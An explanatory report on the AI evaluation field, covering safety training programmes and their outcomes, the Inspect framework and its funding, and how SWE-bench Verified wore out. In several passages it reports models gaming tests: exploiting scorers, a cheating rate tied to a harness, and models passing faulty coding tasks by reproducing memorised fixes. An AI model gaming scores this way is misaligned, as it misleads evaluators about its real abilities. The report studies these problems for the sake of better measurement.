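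In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026) describes the course as a participant. It combined psychometrics (the science of measuring human abilities and traits), statistics, AI and the study of how people use computers. Speakers came from universities, government bodies, AI companies and independent evaluators. In Valencia he presented research, done with Microsoft, on how differences in models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. He says the course made him better at judging whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to (its construct validity), including when he reviews other people's papers. Bootcamps have less time for this problem. His positive account is weak evidence that the course works, because he is only one student and was already doing a PhD in AI.

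The programme's initiator, José Hernández-Orallo, also founded a monthly newsletter on AI evaluation. Its *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Hernández-Orallo, Romero and colleagues, 2026) reported that a cohort of "30+" had reached the final week. Taken literally, this means between one and nine of the 40 had dropped out. There seem to be no published figures on how many earned the diploma, how good their projects were or what jobs they took.

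*2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) announced public recordings of the programme's open seminars, including one on estimating uncertainty. The organisers had hoped to turn the pilot into a full master's degree in the following academic year. The website menu on ValgrAI's *XXXI Matinal de Investigación* (2026), an events page updated in December, still lists the programme under its original name. This suggests that ValgrAI has not abandoned the programme, but it does not show whether it became a degree.

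### Where the alumni go

Most of the outcome data cover AI safety programmes in general, and none of the figures below separate people who went into evaluation from those who went into other safety work.

MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Its best-documented figure is older: *MATS alumni impact analysis*, published in 2024, reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who responded to a survey were working on alignment. Those 72 were 46% of the roughly 157 alumni surveyed. The true share could therefore be as low as 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't respond worked on alignment, or as high as 90%, if all of them did.

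A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, of whom MATS analysed 106, and gives no response rate. The results table lists about 95% of them at an AI safety organisation, but the text beneath it gives a range of 50–80% or more. The table also lists about 81% at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced models. Either most respondents were counted in both categories or there is a coding mistake. MATS warns that the survey over-represents successful alumni and treats its results as an upper bound. It is probably better not to quote a placement rate from this survey.

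Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluating social programmes who is new to AI safety, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026). LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, claims 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it publishes this figure only in its recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, says 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such roles or say how many graduates it counted. ARENA publishes a report with more modest claims and some discussion of their limitations.

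Two of the 17 programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published its full cost per outcome. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began, and none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into these programmes.

### Would they have got there anyway?

A high placement rate may only show that a programme is good at choosing people. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in AI safety, but 65 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The placement rate is 80%, but the programme's effect is 15 percentage points. A programme that took complete outsiders and placed 30 of 100 would have twice that effect if none of them would have entered the field otherwise.

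Some evidence suggests that MATS's applicants are closer to the first case. According to Thomas-Walters, 30% of the alumni MATS surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of fellows said they might otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they might have done it with another mentor. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done such research anyway. However, 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else.

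Thomas-Walters proposes using the admission line to get a better answer. Most of these programmes score applicants and reject the large majority. Someone who just missed the line is probably about as able and as keen as someone who just cleared it, so a large difference in their later careers is likely to come from the programme:

effect at the line = (share working in the field just above it) − (share just below it)

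In a full version, called a regression discontinuity design, the researcher fits a trend to the outcomes on each side of the line and measures the jump between the two trends at the line. Outcomes should improve gradually as applicants get stronger, with or without a fellowship, while only the offer of a place changes abruptly at the line. The study would not need a survey, because anyone can look up jobs and publications, but programmes would need to address consent before reusing application data.

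The assumption about near-misses is plausible. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. If applications predict performance that poorly, scoring a few points above or below the admission cutoff means very little.

Judging by MATS's own numbers, the study could compare fellows with applicants on the waiting list, but it would need more than one cohort. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 63 people whom at least one mentor had ranked but who did not receive an offer. Comparing applicants just above and just below the score that decides which applicants the mentors see would work less well, because those just above it mostly missed out too. In the main research track, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had cleared that score in the ordinary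 way.

Researchers could compare people on the waiting list with the 63 fellows who only just got in. If 60% of the fellows and 45% of the waiting list were working in the field eighteen months later, the margin of error on that 15-point gap would be about 17 points, so the programme might have had no effect. Combining four cohorts would reduce the margin to about 9 points. At three cohorts a year, MATS could collect that many in little over a year, and it may already have usable records from earlier cohorts. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

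None of the 17 programmes had published such a study when Thomas-Walters looked, though researchers have done them in other fields. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared early-career scientists who had narrowly won or missed a Dutch research grant, and found that the winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing its impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. AI Safety Camp, one of the cheapest programmes in the audit, had already commissioned an outside assessment, which looked up the careers of 101 participants and so did not depend on who answered a survey. The assessment had no comparison group, and the assessors warned that people who became more involved after the camp might have done so without it.

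Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the fellowship mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, and that its most important results take 6–18 months to appear. He also said that Coefficient Giving had done detailed internal studies of MATS but never published them. Thomas-Walters answered that the design could also measure speed, by comparing how long each group took to find a first job.

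A more serious objection came from someone who has worked with ML4Good and expects the best three participants in a cohort of 15 often to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would miss this. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This answers the objection well for jobs, but less well for new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS. If he is right, helping to create Apollo may have done more for AI evaluation than dozens of placements, and no study of marginal applicants would detect that effect.

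Even a clear jump at the line would not show whether the field had grown. If a fellow takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the programme has changed who does the work without changing how much gets done. Finding out requires asking employers whom they would have hired instead, and none of the 17 programmes has published an answer.

### Degrees or apprenticeships

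The organisers of the International Programme argue that academic credentials can give decision-makers a signal they need that evaluators' work is reliable. Officials who act on test results often cannot judge the evaluator's methods, and have probably never heard of MATS. Hernández-Orallo's position supports this argument to some extent. Europa Press' *Un investigador de la UPV, entre los 60 expertos que asesorarán* reports that he is one of 60 experts chosen in July 2026 to advise the European Commission's AI Office on, among other things, how to evaluate general-purpose models. Universities can also keep a subject going after a funder loses interest. There are other signs that a discipline is forming. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* announced its first workshop, to be held in October 2026, for researchers in machine learning, statistics and psychometrics.

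The arguments for short apprenticeships are that they are fast and that they teach skills that are hard to write down. A fellow can finish a project in ten weeks, while a new degree takes years to approve and teach, and the models will have changed several times by then. Hobbhahn strongly recommends starting with a hands-on project and learning general skills later if they turn out to be missing.

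Fellowships also work as credentials. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A study comparing applicants on either side of the admission line could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the name on the CV, because successful applicants get both. These informal credentials may be less fair than a diploma. MATS found that, among types of reference, those from people at AI safety organisations were most strongly linked to selection, which helps applicants who already know someone in the field.

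A degree therefore seems most valuable for people who will set standards, approve results or defend them in court. In those jobs a grounding in statistics matters, and outsiders need a reason to trust the person doing the work. Someone who wants to build tests for next year's models is probably better off with a mentor, if they can find one.

### The shortage of mentors

Thomas-Walters cites a review of the AI safety job market by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build institutions. Kidd also considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd describes them, rather than the fellows, as the programme's main clients.

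MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At that ratio, Żurek's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need roughly 1,700 to 2,100 mentors if each mentor took part once a year, or about 550 to 700 if each took part three times. Andrew Freedman counted only a few dozen organisations in AI evaluation worldwide. Mentors can also come from other safety research, and some programmes use fewer of them, but apprenticeships can't grow as fast as applications.

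Żurek's view seems to conflict with ValgrAI's claim that institutes lack evaluation experts. Both would be true if employers have plenty of promising beginners but few people who can lead a project. Public data on how long evaluation jobs stay vacant, and why searches fail, would help show whether this is the case. If employers lack experienced people, more ten-week places would add to the supply of beginners. MATS's plan for a residency of one to two years, which Kidd described in a fundraising appeal, looks better suited, because people who stay that long might be able to supervise others afterwards. Lectures also use scarce experts more efficiently, since a recorded seminar can reach any number of students.

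### When AI systems write the tests

AI systems can now do much of the work that beginners used to learn on. In May 2026 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues summarised a study in which researchers asked leading coding models to write evaluations of agents. Only 30% of the attempts ran successfully. The models also produced bloated tests, with dozens of superficial measures that largely failed to capture whether the agent had done its task. The researchers worked around these problems by giving a model templates and expert knowledge. The 30% figure is probably out of date, because models have since become much better at programming. But a model that writes flawless code could still choose the wrong thing to measure.

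Models are also becoming useful for checking tests. The same newsletter describes BenchGuard, which uses language models to audit agent benchmarks for less than $15 a run. It found instructions that pointed to the wrong file and scorers that rejected valid answers, including faults that expert reviewers had missed. In TheoPhysEval, a model's answers also exposed errors in specialists' solutions. Subject knowledge is still useful, but evaluators can no longer assume that the expert is right when a model disagrees.

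Programming skill therefore looks like a weaker basis for choosing and training evaluators than it was in 2023. MATS has some evidence for this. Its standard coding test predicted which applicants got in, but not how mentors later rated their work across three cohorts. MATS could only check this for people it had admitted, most of whom presumably scored well, and the narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to see. Its analysis still recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

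AI help also makes it harder to assess trainees. MATS gives some applicants a test of research taste, meaning their sense of which questions and experiments are worthwhile. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that applicants who misused AI on the test scored high, but mentors rarely chose them. Judging by scores alone would have overrated these applicants, as it can overrate AI agents that cheat.

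The skills still worth teaching are deciding what to measure, telling whether a test measures it, and judging how strong a conclusion a score can support. But people have usually learned these by building tests themselves and seeing them go wrong. Courses could instead give students AI-written tests with planted faults and ask them to find the faults before running anything. Running a $15 BenchGuard audit on the same tests would show which faults only the students catch.

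## What does shared evaluation software do, and who keeps it working?

An evaluation framework gives tests the same layout, which makes their faults easier to find. Inspect, a framework that AISI released as free, open-source software in May 2024, has become a common choice for safety testing.

### One task in Inspect

An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. One example in UK AISI's *Tutorial* is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model searches a Linux machine for a hidden string called the flag. The dataset has one entry per challenge, with the instructions, any files the model needs and the correct flag.

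The solver is the series of steps the model goes through. For a quiz, it may only need to send the question and collect the answer. UK AISI's *Inspect* gives a longer example, a test of whether models can follow a character's false beliefs, in which the model reasons step by step, answers, and then criticises its own answer. The capture-the-flag exercise uses a ready-made agent called react, in which the model repeatedly reasons about the problem, runs a shell command or some Python code, and reads the output. It gets three attempts at the answer, and the run stops after 30 messages.

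Running code that a model has just written is risky, so the commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. When the agent submits an answer, the scorer checks whether the correct flag appears in it. This check is fast and needs no judgement, but an agent that submitted ten possible flags at once would pass if one of them was right. An agent with internet access would also pass if it found the flag in an online write-up.

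Every run produces a log of the settings, messages and scores. Evaluators can read the log in a viewer or turn it into a table of item-level results, with one row per challenge. They can also have another model search the transcripts for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness or a broken set-up.

The settings are worth recording because they can change the score a lot. If a model had a 40% chance of finding the flag on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, allowing three attempts would raise its success rate to 78%.

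Evaluators can replace one part without changing the others. When many different answers could be right, they can swap the flag check for a scorer that uses a language model to mark answers. They can also replace react with a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. This makes it fairly easy to find out how much of a score comes from the harness. The harness accounted for a large share of Muse Spark's cheating rate.

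### Why two frameworks can give one model different scores

Two other well-known frameworks are older than Inspect. The lm-evaluation-harness, from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, runs models on many benchmarks using public prompts. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* reports that hundreds of papers have used the harness. HELM, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives access to many companies' models through one interface. It measures qualities such as efficiency and bias as well as accuracy, according to CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

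In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was running a public leaderboard that used EleutherAI's harness. Users noticed that the leaderboard's scores for Meta's LLaMA models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, were much lower than those in Meta's own paper. For *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face staff ran the same questions through the harness, HELM and the code written by MMLU's creators.

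The prompts differed only slightly; for instance, the harness left out a line naming the subject. The bigger difference was in how each program determined the model's answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and the model gives these probabilities for the next word: "Zygote" 30%, A 25%, B 20%, C 10% and D 5%.

- The original code compared only the four letters. A is the most probable of them, so the model gets the point.
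- HELM had the model write its answer. It writes "Zygote" and gets no point.
- The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter plus the text after it. Suppose the text of answer A is long and has a 2% chance of following its letter, while B's is short and has a 10% chance. A scores 25% × 2% = 0.5% and B scores 20% × 10% = 2%. If C and D score lower than B, the harness records B, and the model gets no point.

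Dividing by the length of the answer would reduce the penalty for long answers, but evaluators have to decide whether to do that. Here are Hugging Face's results for four of the eight models it tested:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
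| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA scores higher than Falcon at both sizes under the first two methods and lower at both under the third. The original code and HELM give nearly the same score for LLaMA-65B, probably because a strong model given five worked examples nearly always answers with a letter.

The scoring method may not explain the whole gap. In a discussion on Hugging Face, users traced part of the gap to a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, the units a model reads. The fault put LLaMA models at a disadvantage, which fits the table. Moving from the original code to the harness lowered LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only 3, while Falcon-7B gained almost 10 points and LLaMA-7B lost 1. Volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model.

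For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM tested the major models itself, published every prompt and answer, and compared its scores with those the developers had reported. It used the same five examples per subject for every model, but had to depart from its standard prompts for Claude.

Agents' scores can also depend on the evaluation framework, as METR (2026) found when it moved from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It ran five models on the same tasks in both frameworks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and that of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both models' task scores were significantly higher in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and agent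 loop suited them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, but METR does not report a significant difference in its task scores.

On a newer and larger set of tasks, each of the three models METR compared got nearly the same result in both frameworks. METR attributes most of the changes in its published horizons to the new tasks and to chance. The choice of framework therefore seems to matter less here than it did for MMLU in 2023. But the choice can still favour some models over others, which METR only knows because it ran the evaluations in both frameworks.

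### How Inspect spread

JJ Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio, built Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). Husain names Anthropic and DeepMind among the companies that adopted it. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reports that more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by November 2024. By June 2026, more than 240 had, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

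METR and Apollo Research both gave up their own frameworks and switched to Inspect. This is better evidence than the number of contributors, which counts someone who fixed one line the same as someone who wrote a major feature. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its in-house framework before switching, and METR has since built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* is unusually open about the drawbacks of the switch. Apollo expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks converting old tests. It also preferred some of its own technical choices, such as stricter checks on the types of data the code handles. But its staff had found it painful to convert tests into each partner's framework, and they expected Inspect to add features, such as secure sandboxes for agents, that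 would take Apollo months to build.

Apollo decided to adopt Inspect after a three-month trial, in large part because of the team that develops it. Allaire's team often answered complex questions within hours and sometimes added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it. Apollo also said it was convinced that the team would maintain Inspect for at least a few years, which matters because an organisation that adopts a shared framework depends on its maintainers as well as its code.

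### The Engineering Playbook

A framework covers only part of what a large evaluation needs. Teams also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to track their spending on models, and computers. AISI says that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely write down how they did it. In June 2026 it published its own methods as the Engineering Playbook, with links to the code where it could release it. The Playbook has five layers:

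- Evaluate is the testing framework itself.
- Isolate covers sandboxes, and how to match the strength of the containment to the risk of the work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use. It lets an organisation audit the calls its staff make and control the cost.
- Run is the platform researchers work on, including their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale covers running the largest open-weight models (those that anyone can download) on supercomputers.

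Users can take one layer without the others. A student doing the capture-the-flag exercise needs little beyond the first two, while a new government institute might copy all five. AISI spent two years building its version, so the Playbook could save a newcomer a lot of design work. The newcomer would still have to pay for computers, model use and engineers.

### What it costs to keep tests working

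Inspect Evals, a separate project from Inspect, is a library of ready-made tests that run in the Inspect framework. AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, set up the library in 2024. It had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. AISI gives a figure of over 200, which probably counts the tasks within some evaluations separately.

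*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that much of the repository's early growth came from volunteers. Groups of five to ten engineers spent five weeks converting published benchmarks, and a project manager reviewed their plans and code. To check a conversion, the engineers ran a leading model on it and compared the result with the published one. They investigated any gap of more than 5%, which was often necessary because benchmark papers had left out details such as the model's exact settings.

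Money limited how good this check could be. Volunteers were supposed to run the whole benchmark when feasible, but they often used a random sample costing at most $100, or 10–20% of the questions. Suppose a model's true score is 60%, the sample has 100 questions, and the 5% limit means five percentage points. A perfect conversion would fail by chance about a quarter of the time, and a faulty one that lowered the true score by five points would pass about half the time. With 1,000 questions, at ten times the price, the perfect conversion would almost never fail, but the faulty one would still pass about half the time because its true score lies exactly on the limit. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

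Tests also need maintenance after they join the library, because they depend on other people's software, which changes. When a package from Hugging Face moved to version 4.0, some evaluations stopped working. It would be more worrying if a test kept running but gave different results and nobody noticed.

In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which maintained the library under contract to AISI, appealed for $50,000 to keep it going. It had asked AISI to raise its funding from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0, but got enough for 1.2 because of AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to take 20% VAT out of the contract's value. The contract was worth £53,000 for September to November.

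Arcadia had promised contributors a first response to proposed code changes within three days, a follow-up within 24 hours and a response to bug reports within three days. Meeting these targets more than 80% of the time required at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week, but Arcadia expected to have fewer than 45. That left no time for urgent requests or for improving tests with known faults.

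Arcadia had learned about the library's faults by interviewing more than a dozen evaluation researchers and engineers in June and collecting detailed comments from eight AISI and CAISI staff in September. Users didn't trust the tests enough to skip their own checks, so each organisation repeated work that the library was meant to save. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly set up or a model had exploited the scoring. Changing a scorer or sandbox often meant editing the source code. Users running hundreds of copies of a test at once struggled to coordinate them and handle errors.

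The appeal raised the $50,000 it sought. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo gave $10,000 from a fund he distributes for donors, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested that it give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

The extra money brought the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three full-time posts. A year at that rate would cost £360,000, or roughly £4,000 for each of the 90 or so tests the library then had. At the same cost per post, the library would pay for itself if it saved its users a combined three engineers' worth of work a year. That seems very likely, since AISI, CAISI and METR all used it. Funding it is still difficult, because anyone can download the library free and each user can hope that another will pay.

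### Who maintains the software now

On 8 May 2026 the library's maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was "not sustainable". Tests that need different versions of the same software conflict with each other, and thorough checks on every submission would discourage contributors.

New tests now stay in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals keeps a register that points to them. Each entry names one exact version of the code, so later edits do not reach users until someone updates the entry. Automated checks confirm that the version exists, and Anthropic's Claude reviews whether the test looks runnable, matches its description and contains anything dangerous. The older standards for validity and scoring are now recommendations. This makes tests easier to share, but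 users again have to do some of the checking themselves, which they had already complained about.

The 120 or so older tests still need upkeep. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Everyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that show it. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, a language model does the first review of code changes, and a person must review and test any AI-written code before submitting it. There seem to be no published figures for the project's current budget or staff, so it is unclear whether the shortage of 2025 is over or the maintainers have mainly cut the work to fit the budget.

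Inspect has also moved partly out of government. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Allaire has founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that hosts Inspect and other evaluation tools. Anthropic has handed Meridian the development of Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, with the stated aim of keeping it independent of any one AI company. But some people who build around Inspect have little financial security. One developer, whose work Meridian used as the basis for two of its packages, was asking donors on Manifund for $10,000 to cover another month until he could find long-term funding.

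Evaluation software can lose support even at a rich university, as HELM did at Stanford. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that since 1 June 2026 volunteers have maintained HELM as best they can, with no new features and no new evaluations on its leaderboards. The core software will probably work for a long time, but the parts that depend on companies' models may break as those companies change their systems or withdraw old models.

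### Is it safe for everyone to use the same tools?

There is a strong case that sharing evaluation software saves effort. Running a complicated agent benchmark used to require a long set-up, but Inspect Evals reduces it to a single command. Nobody has estimated the total savings, as RTI tried to do for TREC. The users' praise in Arcadia's appeal is weak evidence, since Arcadia requested it to help raise money. Apollo's and METR's decisions to abandon working software are stronger evidence.

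Two groups that run the same version of a test with the same settings can compare their scores, which was often impossible before, but any mistakes in the test affect both groups' scores. An AISI researcher wrote in support of the appeal that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. This saved CAISI work, but if that code had a fault, the British and American institutes could get the same wrong result, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Abbas and colleagues list this among the risks of their own project.

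More users also means more people looking for faults. The LLaMA problem was found because users complained, and they had grounds to complain because Meta had published a higher score from different code. If everyone had used the harness, the low score would have been the only one. HELM was an independent check on the harness, so its decline is a loss even for people who never used it. Evaluators could replace some of that protection by running important tests through a second, separately written program and comparing the answers question by question, much as METR did task by task. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for results, should make that easier.

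Dependence on a single funder has already caused trouble. A library used by two governments lost maintenance staff because of a tax rule and one agency's budget. Because the code is open, users could in principle carry on without AISI, but they would need to find the engineers. Moving Inspect to a nonprofit reduces its dependence on one government only if the nonprofit has other sources of money.

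The last risk is that people build the tests that the software makes easy. Defaults are the clearest example. When an Inspect user asks for a language model to mark the answers and doesn't name one, the model under test marks its own answers. A careful evaluator will change this, but a beginner may not notice. Ready-made agents have a similar effect. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR underestimates models because it tests them with Inspect's tools instead of Claude Code or Codex. Inspect can run both, so this is now more METR's choice than a limit of the software. Using the same agent for every model makes the models easier to compare, but may show less of what each can do.

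The library also leans towards tests that are easy to run. A catalogue of about 110 tests from Inspect Evals lists about 40 under knowledge and reasoning, most of them sets of questions, and six under scheming. The software is probably not the main reason, since it handles agents well and the maintainers said they preferred agent tests to simple quizzes. They also preferred established benchmarks with published results to check against, and generally turned down tests by individuals that nobody else had published or adopted. Both rules favour older kinds of test, but the register does not enforce them. Its new entries should therefore help show whether the rules were keeping out more unusual tests or researchers were not writing many.

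## How does a benchmark become common property, and why does it wear out?

Researchers publish far more benchmarks than they use. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found 445 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced a test for language models or substantially changed an old one. Wei's *Successful language model evals* names five benchmarks from a five-year period that clearly succeeded, meaning that researchers trust them and breakthrough papers use them. Wei says there are other good ones.

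### What makes researchers adopt one

Wei, who created two fairly popular benchmarks, noticed that successful benchmarks usually had an important paper claiming a strong result on them. GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, spread along with papers showing that models do better when they reason step by step. It also helped that anyone can understand what solving such problems means.

Most of Wei's other advice is about convenience. A benchmark should produce a single number, take little work to run and have at least 1,000 questions to limit random variation in the score. Wei admired BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but found it very painful to run, and he thinks this is why few people used it. He offers to run his own benchmarks on other people's models, because anyone whose model does well will promote the test. He also suggests winning over managers, who can ask their staff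 to use it. Wei does insist on accurate grading and a meaningful task, but much of his advice would also help a bad benchmark spread.

Like the shared speech tests, a popular benchmark gives researchers comparable results and a way to try out ideas with few resources. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks. Researchers often tried a design on it before scaling up to ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Benchmarks also influence what people work on. Wei thinks choosing which test to improve on is a key part of leading a research team. Koch and Peterson blame this influence over research choices for AI's monoculture.

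### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They collected problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. An agent gets a report and the code as it stood before the change, and must edit the code to fix the problem. The scorer then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the agent has solved the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the agent hasn't broken anything else.

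OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models could work autonomously, one of the risks its safety policy covers. Its staff found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to produce a warning with the exact wording the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

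OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a repair of the SWE-bench benchmark. OpenAI had three developers check each of 1,699 tasks and discarded any task in which at least one of them found a serious fault, which removed 68% of the tasks. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33% on those 500, up from 16% on the original benchmark.

The new version had nearly everything on Wei's list, including a single percentage score, a task that any programmer understands and a leading laboratory behind it. Its main shortfall was that it had only 500 tasks, half his minimum. Companies soon quoted their scores when they announced new models.

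By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year earlier. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores, and it urged other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One hidden test called a function by the name "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Another task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one. OpenAI audited only these hard tasks, and the 82 it found faulty make up 16% of the benchmark. That is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, had estimated in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

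OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three leading models about each task over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, repeated details of the task's description and fix word for word. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models were likely to have seen answers, because the tasks came from public websites.

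Even fixes that legitimately passed the tests were often not good enough for maintainers to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human fixes that the projects had already adopted, so METR rescaled the results to count the human acceptance rate as 100%. On that scale, the automatic scores were still 24 percentage points too high on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

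OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the new test, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

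Others had also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports an audit of all the tasks, which judged 15–24% of them unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

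The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a commercial motive for its February announcement, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's evidence seems sound. It published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch still runs it. But OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, endorsed its successor and then declared both unfit, which is a lot of influence for one competitor to have over the benchmarks used to compare models.

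No single replacement seems to have taken over. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (November 2026) examines several newer coding tests, including FrontierCode, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Saturation, leaks and wrong answers

When a benchmark becomes too easy for models (saturation), it needs harder questions. Contamination and wrong answer keys are faults in the test. Contamination makes scores too high because models remember answers, while wrong answer keys make scores too low because they mark correct answers wrong.

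When a benchmark has both faults, the total can look normal. Suppose 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks reject every honest solution. A model that had never seen the benchmark could then score at most 83.6%. Model A solves 95% of the 418 fair tasks. Model B solves 90% of them but also reproduces memorized original fixes for 31 of the faulty ones. Model B therefore scores about 81% and Model A about 79%, both below the 83.6% limit.

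| Model | Fair tasks solved (of 418) | Faulty tasks passed (of 82) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 397 | 0 | 79.4% |
| B | 376 | 31 | 81.4% |

B gets the higher score despite being the weaker programmer. The 31 is realistic, because OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting.

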